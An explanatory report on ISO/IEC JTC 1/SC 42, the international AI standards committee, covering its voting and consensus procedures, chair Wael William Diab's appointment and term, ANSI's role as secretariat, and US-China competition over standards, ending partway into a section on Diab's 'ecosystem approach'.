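# Who leads ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42: Wael William Diab, ANSI and the "ecosystem approach" to AI standards

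## What is SC 42, and how does it make decisions?

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, usually shortened to SC 42, is the international committee that writes standards for artificial intelligence. Some of its documents define terms, some give guidance, and some set requirements that an auditor can check. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses. The committee's full name starts with its two parent organisations and ends with the committee itself.

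### ISO, IEC, JTC 1 and SC 42

ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, which deals with electrical and electronic technology. Their members are national standards organisations, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States or DIN for Germany. ISO calls its members "member bodies" and IEC calls them "national committees", but their shared rulebook uses "national body" for both. ISO and IEC each have a board that oversees technical work and must ratify important decisions.

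Information technology concerns both ISO and IEC, so in 1987 they formed a joint technical committee for it, JTC 1. It was their first joint committee, and by its thirtieth anniversary it had 3,062 published standards. Subcommittees do much of the work. SC 7 covers software engineering, SC 27 covers security and privacy, and SC 42 covers AI. Officers of 19 subcommittees attended JTC 1's plenary, or full meeting, in São Paulo in May 2026.

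JTC 1 and its subcommittees vote by the rule of one country, one vote. If a country's ISO and IEC members are different organisations, one of them must take charge, and the country still sends a single delegation.

SC 42's official scope, listed on its ISO page, is to write standards on AI, to serve as the centre and advocate of AI work within JTC 1, and to advise other ISO and IEC committees that want to apply AI in their own fields, such as medical equipment or railways.

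### How the committee began

ISO/IEC JTC 1 unanimously created SC 42 through Resolution 12 at its plenary in Vladivostok, held from 2 to 6 October 2017. The papers that IEC (2017) sent to its board two weeks later list 18 national bodies in favour, including those of the United States, China, Russia, Germany and India. JTC 1 gave three practical reasons: more products were using AI, regulators had begun to take an interest, and its own earlier work on AI consisted of vocabulary, the oldest of it from 1995. The resolution also gave the secretariat to the United States and named Wael William Diab as chair.

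The boards of both parent organizations, ISO and IEC, must ratify a new subcommittee, and ISO's board had comments on SC 42. The subcommittee answered them at its first meeting, in Beijing on 18 to 20 April 2018. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the members passed a resolution adding societal concerns to the programme of work. JTC 1 had already recommended the topic in Vladivostok, along with foundational standards, computational methods and trustworthiness, but had let SC 42 decide its own structure. IEC considered societal concerns part of what it had already approved and took no further action. ISO's board approved the Beijing resolution, and ratification was complete in May 2018. This is why some accounts, including ISO's, date the committee to 2017 and others to 2018.

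In Beijing, SC 42 also took over the work of WG 9, JTC 1's working group on big data. WG 9's projects moved to SC 42 on 7 May 2018, and JTC 1 then closed the group.

### Who takes part

A national body can join as a participating member (P-member) or an observing member (O-member). P-members must vote on every question formally put to the committee and contribute to meetings. O-members receive the documents and may comment and attend meetings. Under the current ISO/IEC procedural rulebook, Directives, Part 1 (2026), a P-member that misses a ballot on a proposal or a draft gets a reminder. If it doesn't give a satisfactory answer within four weeks, it becomes an O-member and must wait a year before it can return to P-membership. Abstaining counts as taking part, so a country with no view on a draft can keep its P-member status by abstaining.

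P-members appoint experts to SC 42's working groups, which draft standards on foundational topics, data, trustworthiness, use cases and applications, and computational methods. These experts act in a personal capacity and do not represent the country that appointed them. That country's national body later votes on the finished text, and it does not have to support what its own expert helped write.

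Liaisons can follow and contribute to the committee's work but cannot vote. Many are other ISO and IEC committees, including the one for lifts and escalators, and others are outside organisations. Those in category A, such as the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International and the engineers' association IEEE, may comment on drafts, nominate experts and propose new standards. Each category C organisation, such as the European Parliament, takes part in only one working group. The committee must treat comments from a liaison organisation as it treats those from a national body, so a well-prepared organisation has a real chance of changing a text, but it cannot block one.

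In September 2025 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 counted 49 P-members, 26 O-members, more than 800 experts and over 85 liaisons.

### From proposal to published standard

Since January 2026, ISO and IEC have used a single set of procedures, which also replaced JTC 1's separate supplement. The table shows the stages an International Standard goes through under these rules, for a committee of SC 42's size.

| Stage | Who acts | Time allowed | What it takes to move on |
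|---|---|---|---|
| New work item proposal | P-members vote | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and experts from at least five that voted yes |
| Working draft | Experts write | Target date set for each project | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee draft | Members and liaisons comment; the chair judges the result | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft | Consensus among P-members |
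| Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft, if needed | All national bodies vote | 6 weeks | The same two tests |
| Publication | The central offices of ISO and IEC | 6 weeks | Correction of remaining errors |

Throughout, the secretariat circulates drafts, compiles comments and tracks deadlines. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project if it does not reach the approval stage, where the final draft goes to a vote, within 36 months. This limit can be extended once, by up to a year.

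ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's standard on AI concepts and terminology, went through these stages in the same order, though under earlier editions of the rules. The text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces outputs such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. It also covers the system's life cycle, from inception to retirement, and the roles of those who make, supply and use it. Other committees can adopt these definitions instead of writing their own.

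**Proposal.** A national body, another committee, the secretariat or a category A liaison can propose a standard, and so can the central offices and boards of ISO and IEC. The proposer names a project leader and supplies a first draft, or at least an outline. A country's no vote counts only if the country gives its reasons. The requirement for experts from five countries is a useful check, since a two-thirds majority might otherwise approve a project that nobody intends to work on. In practice, SC 42 often agrees at a plenary to send a proposal to ballot. It did so in April 2022 for a standard on assessing the impact of AI systems, according to the meeting record of ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The committee's report for the year to September 2025 lists the resulting standard, ISO/IEC 42005, among its publications.

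At the **working draft** stage, the group's experts write the text. An editor keeps it in order and must follow the group's instructions. For ISO/IEC 22989 the editor was Wei Wei of Germany, whom SC 42 reappointed in October 2020. In an interview for ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022), Diab said that academics, regulators, ethicists and people with legal backgrounds took part alongside technologists. This is the chair's own account, and it includes no numbers for any of these groups.

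At the **committee draft** stage, the text leaves the working group and goes to the countries, which comment on it but do not vote. The committee has to respond to every comment. It may send out several drafts until the chair finds that the P-members have reached consensus or the committee abandons the project. If two or more P-members disagree with the secretariat's plan to move a draft forward, the committee must discuss the draft at a meeting.

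In the **enquiry ballot**, every national body in ISO and IEC may vote, including those that are not members of SC 42. A country that votes against the draft must submit technical comments, and a country may not make a yes vote conditional on changes to the text. By Diab's count, 35 countries voted on ISO/IEC 22989 at this stage.

When only P-members vote, the limit of one quarter against is always harder to meet than the requirement of two-thirds in favour. Suppose that all 35 of those countries had been P-members and that each had voted yes or no. Two-thirds would have been 24 votes in favour, but the limit would have allowed only eight against, so the draft would have needed 27. The two-thirds rule matters when many countries that are not P-members vote, because it stops them from simply outvoting the countries that do the committee's work. If 30 P-members split 19 to 11 and another 20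 countries all vote yes, only 22 per cent of the votes are against, but the draft fails because only 63 per cent of the P-members voted for it. The hurdle dates from at least mid-2021, when ISO (2021) described it as approval by at least 75 per cent of the member bodies casting a vote.

**Publication.** A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. If it needs technical changes, it normally returns to countries as a final draft, which they can accept or reject but not change in substance. ISO/IEC 22989 came out on 19 July 2022.

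### What consensus means

This process begins and ends with votes, but in between, experts and countries settle most of the content by consensus. The ISO/IEC Directives define consensus as general agreement, with no sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important part of the interests concerned. Reaching it must also involve trying to take everyone's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus need not be unanimous.

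An objection therefore holds up a draft only if somebody raised it at a meeting with minutes, an important part of the interests concerned maintains it, and it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee agrees on. The leadership must then try in good faith to resolve it. If that fails, the draft can still go forward with the objection on record, because under the rules sustained opposition is no right of veto. Those who still object can appeal. If the leadership doubts whether a revised committee draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of the P-members may settle the matter.

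The definition sets no figure for an "important part", and the committee's leadership decides case by case whose interests are concerned. The chair therefore has considerable discretion, and consults the committee manager, who runs the secretariat's daily work. The national ballots that follow limit that discretion, because a chair who finds consensus where there is none risks losing the enquiry ballot, in which the chair has no vote.

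Decisions that do not concern a draft need only a simple majority of the P-members voting, unless the rules set a higher bar. Proxies are not allowed, and abstentions are not counted. The secretariat can also circulate an uncontroversial question for four weeks and treat silence as approval, though a single objection from a P-member forces a vote. Open disagreement appears to be uncommon at plenaries. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 7th and 11th October 2024 JTC 1/SC 42 Plenary* (2024) treats unanimity as the default and notes only exceptions. But unanimous resolutions are weak evidence of real agreement, since members may have dealt with their differences before the meeting or decided that a point was not worth contesting.

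### Voluntary standards

SC 42's standards are voluntary, and companies may ignore them unless a law or contract requires their use, as when a public buyer requires its suppliers to meet one. National and regional bodies can adopt the text as their own. In Britain, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022) is also BS ISO/IEC 22989 and is free to read. A European edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), followed in June 2023. Adoption gives a standard a local number and a wider readership, but does not by itself make it compulsory. International standards do have a special status under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, so governments have a reason to consider them when writing technical rules.

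## Who is Wael William Diab, and what can the chair decide?

Wael William Diab is an engineer and technology executive who has chaired SC 42 for its whole existence. His background is in Ethernet, the standard for wired computer networks. He worked for the networking equipment maker Cisco and then for the chip company Broadcom. In 2008 he became vice-chair of IEEE 802.3, the working group that writes the Ethernet standard. He later moved to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

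As in that earlier work, the chair of SC 42 has to get competing companies to agree on a text without dictating it. In IEEE 802.3 individual engineers vote, but in SC 42 countries do, so the chair also has to deal with delegates who may have no authority to change their country's position on the spot.

*Wael Diab*, an undated biography on the OECD's AI policy website, credits him with more than 885 patents, degrees in electrical engineering and economics from Stanford, and over twenty years as an executive at large Silicon Valley companies. In September 2026, ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) described him as vice president of AI, IoT standardization and strategy at Futurewei Technologies and still chair of SC 42. (IoT, the internet of things, means physical devices connected to a network.) Futurewei is Huawei's US research subsidiary, though ANSI's notice does not mention the connection.

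The same notice lists three honours. The newest is a place on The AI Policy 100 (2026), an index of influential people in AI policy from Knowledge Networks and Regulating AI. In 2023, ISO gave SC 42 its Lawrence D. Eicher Leadership Award, which Diab and the committee manager, Heather Benko, accepted in Brisbane. In 2025, ANSI gave Diab its Edward Lohse Information Technology Medal. The ISO and ANSI awards show that the organisations he works with think well of him, but they are not independent assessments, since ISO is one of SC 42's parent organisations and ANSI runs its secretariat.

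### Two accounts of the 2017 appointment

According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, JTC 1 passed a resolution in Vladivostok appointing "Mr. Wael William Diab (US)" as chair. The official account doesn't mention his employer or any rival candidates.

Eight months later, Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018) gave a more political account in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, an analysis for the think tank New America. They reported that countries had hotly contested the secretariat before ANSI won it, and that China received a consolation "of sorts" when Beijing hosted the first meeting and a senior director at Huawei became chair.

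The two accounts agree on who got which post. The official one shows who made the decision and which country was listed beside Diab's name, but resolutions do not normally record earlier bargaining. JTC 1 decided the chair and the secretariat in the same resolution, so it is possible that one was traded for the other, even though the vote was unanimous.

The evidence for a trade is thin, though. Ding and colleagues attribute their account of the contest over the secretariat to "people familiar with the process", but they give no source for the idea that the chair was a consolation, which may be their own reading. They also quote a Chinese article that celebrated the Beijing meeting. The quoted passage presents a post as convener, or group leader, as China's success and does not mention Diab. An official of the China Electronic Standardization Institute did become convener of the study group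 on computational approaches. The article is only one source, but it would have been a natural place to mention the chair if Chinese officials had thought of it as theirs.

A US chair can work for a Chinese company because companies take part in standards work through the countries where they operate, and Huawei had staff in the United States. The "(US)" after Diab's name identifies the country through which he came to the committee, not where his employer has its headquarters. ISO's records of other appointments also leave out employers. *2026年 TMB 決議 （1- 32）* (2026), ISO's bilingual collection of resolutions, lists each chair's name, nominating national body and years of term.

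### The 2019 export listing

In May 2019 the US Department of Commerce put Huawei on its Entity List, so anyone exporting American technology to the company needed a licence. The listing did not bar Huawei's employees from attending or chairing standards meetings. But experts exchange technical information at these meetings, and American companies were unsure whether sharing it with Huawei's experts counted as an export, so some held back. IEEE barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals, then dropped the restriction within days.

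The department dealt with much of the problem in June 2020 by allowing companies to share certain technology with Huawei without a licence if they did so to develop a standard in a recognised type of standards organisation. The change responded to a concern that American companies would lose influence if they stayed silent in meetings where Huawei could still speak.

SC 42 kept its chair throughout, meeting in Tokyo after the listing and then online during the pandemic. It is harder to say whether the listing affected Diab's own employer, because the dated evidence places him at Huawei in June 2018 and at Futurewei in September 2026 but does not cover the years between.

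### Powers and limits

The ISO/IEC Directives make the chair responsible for running the committee's process and for making several decisions, most of which someone else can check.

| Matter | What the chair does | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Runs them, sums up the views expressed and makes sure that decisions are clearly worded | P-members take the decisions |
| New proposals | May shorten the ballot from 12 weeks to 8 | P-members decide whether to start the project |
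| Committee drafts | Judges whether there is consensus | P-members can settle a doubtful case by a two-thirds vote, and national ballots follow |
| After an enquiry ballot | Decides the next step with the secretariat, such as a final draft or another round of comments | The chair cannot turn a failed ballot into a successful one |
| Strategy | Sees that the committee has a business plan and follows it | JTC 1 reviews the plan, and each new project needs its own approval |

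The power to judge consensus probably matters most, because the definition leaves much room for judgement. A chair can also affect the pace of work by letting a discussion run or calling for a decision. These powers don't let the chair add a requirement to a standard or keep one out against the members' wishes.

Diab shares some of these decisions with the chairs of other committees. SC 42 now has more joint working groups, which it shares with other committees, than working groups of its own. In June 2026 ISO's Technical Management Board clarified who decides the next step after a joint group's draft has been through its enquiry ballot. According to *TMB Resolutions 2026* (2026), the chair of the committee that administers the project must decide together with the chairs of the other committees involved. For a standard on AI in health care, for example, Diab would need to agree on the next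 step with the chair of ISO's health informatics committee.

A chair must act in a purely international capacity and set aside any national position, so Diab cannot also serve as a US delegate to SC 42. Other people present the American position, and he has no vote.

The rule addresses a chair's ties to a country more directly than ties to a company. A chair can give up a national role during a meeting, but still has an employer that may sell products covered by the standards under discussion. ISO's council has extended the organisation's conflict-of-interest policy to technical committees. In June 2026 the Technical Management Board approved an interpretation of how the policy applies to them and asked for the guidance to be made public. The policy came more than eight years after Diab's appointment, so it is weak evidence of how anyone handled such questions in 2017.

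The clearest example on record of the chair guiding strategy is the yearly planning exercise that SC 42 introduced for all its subgroups. Each group lists the work it expects to do within 12 months, within 36 months and after five years or more. In the 2025 plan, the group on data put data management for AI agents in the first period, the origin and history of data in the second, and data stored or processed by quantum computers in the third. The group on computational methods listed a possible topic related to artificial general intelligence for the long term.

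The committee uses these plans alongside proposals from countries, suggestions from liaisons and a twice-yearly workshop series. This gives the leadership real influence over what members discuss before anyone drafts a formal proposal. Diab's part is hard to separate from other people's, because the business plan credits the exercise to SC 42 and defines the leadership team broadly, to include the chair, the committee manager, the leaders and secretariats of the subgroups, and the editors. Ideas also come up from the groups. A topic on a group's five-year list still has to pass the usual proposal ballot.

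From October 2026, ISO's technical committees are to use a new template for their business plans. The ISO board has also asked all chairs and committee managers to complete an online course on strategic planning by December 2027.

**Appeals.** A national body that thinks a committee has broken the rules or decided wrongly can appeal, if necessary up to the boards of ISO and IEC. Under the ISO/IEC rules, the boards consider appeals about new proposals and about drafts at the committee, enquiry and final stages. In 2026, for example, Australia and Canada appealed over a proposed risk management guideline in another ISO committee. The Technical Management Board let the project continue, but told the working group to deal with every comment about overlap with existing standards and to report back. In 2025 the board decided not to process any further a Russian appeal against a published standard,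 ISO 9612.

### How long a chair may serve

The secretariat of a subcommittee nominates its chair, and the parent committee approves the choice. For SC 42, the secretariat is ANSI and the parent committee is JTC 1. A first term can last up to six years, and extensions can bring the total to nine.

In May 2024 ISO listed Diab's term as running until the end of 2024, and by June 2026 it listed the end of 2027. Whether that fits within nine years depends on when the count begins.

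| Starting point | Nine years end | Total by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017, when JTC 1 appointed Diab | October 2026 | About 10 years and 3 months |
| January 2018, the next calendar year | December 2026 | 10 years |
| May 2018, when ISO and IEC completed ratification | May 2027 | About 9 years and 7 months |
| January 2019, the first full year after ratification | December 2027 | 9 years |

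Only the last of these reaches the end of 2027 without exceeding the limit. It also fits ISO's normal practice of stating chairs' terms in whole calendar years, often three at a time. Three such terms ending in December 2027 would begin in January 2019, and the second would end in December 2024, as ISO showed. This is a reconstruction, however, and JTC 1 may have counted differently or granted an exception. The limit has no stated starting date, so the dates alone do not establish a breach.

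The Technical Management Board tightened its reading of the limit in June 2025. In Resolution 49/2025, printed in ISO's *TMB Resolutions 2025* (2025), the board describes the nine years as a "cumulative lifetime cap" within the same committee, so a chair cannot step down for a year and start again. The board will consider exceptions only in exceptional circumstances, and a request must include a clear justification and show that the committee has been working on succession. The resolution does not specify how to count a chair's first months in a new committee, and Diab's case depends on that count. His previous term was due to expire at the end of 2024, so JTC 1 had presumably agreed to the extension before the board passed the resolution.

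*第93回 ISO/TMB（技術管理評議会）結果報告* (Saruhashi, 2025), a report in Japanese by Japan's member of the board, records some of the discussion behind the resolution. According to the report, ISO introduced the limit to bring in new leaders and ideas and to prevent influence from being concentrated among the same people for too long. One view at the meeting was that finding a successor is the secretariat's duty and that the board should allow no exceptions. Others wanted clear conditions for granting exceptions. Members also argued that the limit should apply to subcommittees, such as SC 42, as well as to the technical committees above them.

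The board has continued to grant exceptions. In May 2025, a month before the resolution, it gave the chair of the biotechnology committee three extra years, and in April 2026 it gave the chair of the tobacco committee one extra year. Neither decision concerns SC 42, but they show that a chair can lawfully serve for more than nine years, with an extension as long as a full three-year term.

### Who comes next

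ISO's committees can choose a chair's successor up to a year in advance. The successor serves as chair-elect and learns the job before taking over. JTC 1 is doing this for its own chair. According to ISO, the Technical Management Board appointed ANSI's nominee, Laura Lindsay, in January 2026 as chair-elect for that year and as chair from 2027 to 2029.

At its plenary in May 2026, ISO/IEC JTC 1 announced chairs-elect for subcommittees SC 7 and SC 34, who take over in 2027, but named none for SC 42. This would be expected if Diab's term runs to the end of 2027, since a successor on the same timetable would become chair-elect that year.

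The next chair does not have to come from the United States. Saruhashi noted that someone at the June 2025 meeting asked whether secretariats were looking for candidates only in their own countries. The reply was that a planned change to the Directives would encourage them to consider people from elsewhere. The board's staff also suggested looking to developing countries, through partnerships in which an experienced member trains a newer one. ANSI would still nominate the chair, and JTC 1 would still have to approve the nomination.

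## What does ANSI do as secretariat, and how is that separate from speaking for the United States?

ANSI is a private non-profit organisation, not part of the US government. Its members include government agencies, companies, professional societies, trade associations, standards developers, and consumer and labour groups. It is the US member of ISO and represents the country in IEC through the US National Committee. *Using AI Responsibly* (2023), an ANSI news release about ISO/IEC 42001, describes ANSI's mission as improving the global competitiveness of American business and the quality of life in the United States.

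That is a national mission, but ANSI must set national interests aside when it acts as SC 42's secretariat. Other secretariats are in the same position, because ISO and IEC give the job only to a national body that intends to take an active part in the committee's work. The organisation that administers a committee therefore normally has a national position of its own.

### Running the committee

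Heather Benko, an ANSI employee, does the secretariat's daily work as committee manager. She circulates drafts, compiles comments, launches the committee's own ballots and prepares the agenda for each plenary. She must post the decisions within 48 hours of a meeting and send the minutes within four weeks. She also advises the chair and project leaders on procedure, helps to set target dates and can propose cancelling a project that is far behind schedule or has too little support. ANSI also nominates the chair, whom two-thirds of the JTC 1 P-members that vote must approve.

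ISO and IEC require both the chair and the secretariat to be neutral, acting in a "purely international capacity". A chair can meet part of this duty by not serving as a national delegate. ANSI cannot stop being the US member while it runs SC 42, so in practice the separation depends on different people running the secretariat and representing the United States.

### Who settles the US position

The US Technical Advisory Group (TAG), not Benko, decides how the United States votes. INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, manages the group. INCITS's *AI*, an undated page, lists the group's four officers, who come from CertientAI, Google, Accenture and Microsoft. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, also undated, lists members including IBM, Intel, Nvidia, the tractor maker John Deere, the defence company Lockheed Martin and the health-care provider Kaiser Permanente.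 Mitsubishi Electric's US research laboratory is also a member, so a US position can reflect the views of foreign-owned companies.

INCITS manages the group that settles the US position, which puts some distance between that group and the people who run the committee. ANSI uses a different arrangement for some other committees. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC Joint Technical Committee (JTC) 1, Information Technology*, INCITS staff run the international secretariats for programming languages, data management, cloud computing and data centres, while ANSI's own staff run those for biometrics and AI.

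### One company's objection

Suppose an American software company believes a committee draft would make it keep far more AI activity records than it can afford to store. It cannot send a comment to SC 42 on its own behalf, so it takes the objection to the TAG. Another member, such as a hospital group, might disagree because it wants more detailed records to investigate mistakes.

If the TAG backs the company, ANSI, as the national body, submits the objection as a US comment. Benko then adds it to the comments from other countries and from liaisons, and must treat it as she would treat one from Japan or Brazil. She circulates the full set within four weeks of the deadline, along with a proposal, agreed with the chair and the project leader, to discuss the draft at a meeting, revise it or move it to the enquiry ballot.

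Suppose the experts reject the US comment and the draft goes to the enquiry ballot. The TAG can settle on a no vote, which ANSI casts with technical reasons. Countries send these votes to ISO's central office, not to Benko, and she and the chair see the results when voting closes. If 35 countries vote and only the United States is against, the draft passes with less than 3 per cent opposed. The rules encourage countries without a national consensus to abstain, so if the TAG cannot agree, the United States may well do so, and the company's objection would not affect the count.

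### Where neutrality could fail

A biased secretariat could help its own country without interfering with a vote. It could propose moving a draft forward while another country's objection was still unresolved, or leave that objection out of the minutes. The minutes matter because sustained opposition counts only if it was raised at a meeting with minutes.

Members can correct both problems. Two P-members can force a meeting about a draft that the secretariat wants to move forward. Members have four weeks to comment on the minutes, and if one objects, the minutes stay unconfirmed until the next meeting. Papers for decision are due six weeks before a plenary, and the committee can act on a late one only if every P-member present agrees. The secretariat also has no say in whether a country's reasons for opposing a new project are good enough.

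A P-member can appeal within eight weeks if it thinks SC 42 has broken the rules or acted against the interests of trade, safety, health or the environment. The appeal goes first to JTC 1, whose secretariat is also ANSI. ANSI's staff there must tell all the P-members about the appeal and consult ISO's chief executive, but JTC 1 makes the decision. A country that loses can appeal to the boards of ISO and IEC. Work on the draft continues during the appeal, up to and including the final vote, so a country could win after the text is practically finished.

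If ANSI persistently failed in its duties, JTC 1 could take the secretariat away by a simple majority. ANSI, as JTC 1's secretariat, would then have to ask other countries whether they wanted the job. If more than one volunteered, the boards would choose between them. In March 2026, ISO's board chose Sweden over Iran and Russia as secretariat of a subcommittee on automated mining, according to the Japanese Standards Association's collection *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026).

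The weakest part of the separation is that ANSI is the secretariat of both SC 42 and its parent committee, JTC 1. A country with a complaint about ANSI's work for SC 42 has to send it to other ANSI staff. Those staff have no vote on the outcome, though, and the country can take the complaint past them to ISO and IEC in Geneva.

### What the Versailles plenary decided

The October 2024 plenary in Versailles tested that separation, because the United States lost several decisions that ANSI's own employee then had to carry out. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists 34 resolutions. In them, members appointed group leaders for 2025 to 2027, extended deadlines, clarified the scope of projects and approved the business plan. They also agreed to set up a joint group on how to assess whether AI systems meet requirements, and a liaison with an association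 of film and television engineers. None approved the text of a standard.

Thirteen of the 34 record at least one objection or abstention, even though the committee's default is unanimity. The United Kingdom objected six times at this meeting and the United States four. All four US objections were to holding a ballot on a new project.

| Proposed project | Countries that objected | Country of the nominated editor |
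|---|---|---|
| Framework for describing machine-learning models | UK, US | China |
| Guidance on removing identities from training data | US | India |
| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | Australia, UK, US | India |
| Guidance on the quality of generative AI output | Australia, Germany, UK, US | India |

All four resolutions passed, and each asked Benko to launch the ballot. A year later, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 listed model description and the quality of generative AI output among its new areas of work, so at least two of the projects appear to have gone ahead. This is good evidence that running the secretariat does not let the United States block work it opposes. It is weaker evidence against subtler favours, such as in how the secretariat words a proposal or how quickly it deals with one.

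The resolutions give no reasons for the objections. Only one of the four projects had a Chinese nominee as editor, and the United States had allies in three of its four objections, so it would be a mistake to read the objections as a campaign against China.

Seven people drafted the resolutions: Diab, Benko and one member each from Britain, France, Japan, the Philippines and the United States. That mix makes it harder for the secretariat to slip in its own wording. ANSI's staff and the US experts have formally separate roles, but they still work together and know each other well. For example, Rohit Israni, whom INCITS lists as chair of the TAG, helped Diab and Benko plan SC 42's public workshops, which the rules allow.

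The members met under an earlier edition of the rules. In a letter of 1 May, ISO (2026) told its committees that the current edition would come out on 1 July and take effect on 5 October.

### How many posts the United States holds

SC 42's 2025 business plan lists 19 officer posts.

| Country | Posts | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | Chair, committee manager, convenor for data, co-convenor for finance |
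| Ireland | 4 | Convenors for foundational standards and trustworthiness, secretary for trustworthiness, co-convenor for finance |
| Japan | 3 | Convenor and secretary for use cases, convenor for health |
| United Kingdom | 2 | Both co-convenors for testing |
| Australia, China, France, Italy, South Africa, Switzerland | 1 each | Convenors or co-convenors of working groups |

The United States holds the two most senior posts, but Ireland, with a far smaller economy, holds as many posts in total. One Irish expert, Aditya Mohan, fills two of Ireland's posts. Four of the 19 posts, including the American post in finance, belong to the partner committees in joint groups. Without those four, Ireland has more posts than the United States.

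A convenor leads a working group's discussions and reports its recommendations to SC 42. The group works by consensus, and the convenor must set aside any national position. SC 42 appoints convenors for up to three years at a time, with no limit on reappointment, and votes if there is more than one candidate. A long-serving convenor can therefore have a lasting effect on how a group works, but cannot decide what countries will accept.

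Editors work more closely with the text. In Versailles, members reappointed editors to 27 posts. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had four each, South Korea had three, and China and the United States had two each. Stephen Kwan held both of the American posts. These were reappointments, so they don't cover every project, but they suggest the United States is stronger in running SC 42 than in editing its standards.

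ANSI's administrative role extends well beyond AI. It lists US-held secretariats for JTC 1 and seven of its subcommittees. At a plenary in Chengdu in November 2025, JTC 1 chose ANSI's nominee, Laura Lindsay, as its next chair. China hosted the meeting, and 27 P-members attended, including China, Russia and Iran. From January 2027, SC 42 and its parent committee, JTC 1, will both have chairs nominated by ANSI and staff provided by ANSI.

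### Does holding these posts matter?

*What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023) summarises a common view in Washington that standards are an important part of technological competition and that China is taking over the organisations that write them. A company whose technology becomes the standard gets a head start and may collect patent royalties. On this view, a secretariat or chair is worth having partly because a rival would otherwise have it.

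Sheehan and Feldgoise, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accept that standards matter but think the fear of a Chinese takeover is exaggerated. China participated in 465 ISO committees in 2005 and 668 in 2021, the third most of any country. But it held only 69 secretariats in 2021, slightly fewer than in 2016, and ranked sixth, behind Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan.

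They also read what 15 American organisations, mostly industry associations, had told the US government about Chinese behaviour in standards bodies. Only one described a case of undue influence, and two more said the concern existed. The evidence is modest because the sample is small and, as Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge, some respondents may have feared retaliation in China or an overreaction in Washington. There are also documented abuses. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Chinese participants in two telecommunications meetings were under orders to vote for Huawei's proposal.

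They mainly argue that manipulation rarely benefits a country, because it has to get a bad standard past everyone else, and companies can then ignore it. They see more danger in the United States cutting public funding or trying to exclude China. They recommend tracking abuses and helping more Americans take part.

The two sides disagree more about whether influence within the rules is itself a threat than about what China does. Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge the worry that even a Chinese delegation that follows the rules adds to the power of the Chinese state. They also note that whoever writes an early draft often has an outsized effect on the final text. If so, a country worried about its influence over AI standards should care about editors and experts at least as much as about the secretariat. Patent royalties probably matter less here than in telecommunications, because SC 42's best-known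 standards cover terminology and management, not patented technology.

### US and Chinese policy in 2025 and 2026

The US government has wanted a larger role in AI standards since at least February 2019, when an executive order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to plan federal involvement. Its language has since become more competitive. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called for using the US position in standards bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence. In February 2026 the new centre announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, which is also intended to support US leadership in international bodies.

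These goals are in tension with ANSI's duties as secretariat. Federal agencies can legitimately pursue them by sending experts and arguing for a position in the TAG, but asking Benko to favour the American side would mean asking her to break the committee's rules.

Chinese officials are also trying to coordinate their country's work. On 8 April 2026 the China Electronics Standardization Institute brought more than 30 senior figures and experts to a symposium in Beijing, with officials from three government bodies. According to *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, an unnamed Huawei speaker reported on progress in SC 42, and Alibaba reported on work in the Internet Engineering Task Force. The meeting supports the view that China treats international standards as a matter of national strategy, but its purpose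 was to deal with weaknesses. Chinese companies expanding abroad were struggling to adapt to foreign rules, and their technical standards were poorly coordinated with industry's needs.

China also uses SC 42's work at home. In October 2025 it published GB/T 46347, a voluntary standard for grading how well organisations manage AI risks. The standard draws on SC 42's risk guidance, ISO/IEC 23894. The institute has announced trial assessments in software, internet services, finance and the defence industry. SESEC expects that companies may soon need such an assessment to do business with Chinese customers, as has happened with other voluntary standards.

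Europe adopted the same SC 42 guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, in 2024. This weakens Sheehan and Feldgoise's argument that companies can ignore a bad standard. Even if a company is free to ignore the standard, it may find it much harder to ignore a customer or regulator that has based requirements on it.

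## What does Diab mean by an "ecosystem approach", and does the record support it?

Diab uses "ecosystem approach" to mean that a committee should decide what a standard requires by looking at both the technology and how people use, regulate and judge AI. It should then publish general standards that other committees can adapt to fields such as medicine or finance. He has described SC 42 in these terms since its first year.

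### How the idea developed

In January 2019, Diab gave a talk that included a slide headed "Ecosystem Approach" at a workshop of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. His argument was mostly commercial. He described AI as a collection of technologies, deployed by organisations that start from their customers, products and regulatory duties. AI standards therefore had to cover more than traditional interoperability, which lets products from different makers work together. Another slide covered ethics, partly because public concern would affect how quickly and widely people adopted AI.

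By the December 2022 interview with ANSI, regulation and ethics had become central to Diab's account of the approach. He said that SC 42 was addressing trustworthiness, ethics and effects on society at the same time as the technical work. He also argued that shared international standards make it cheaper to build systems for many countries.

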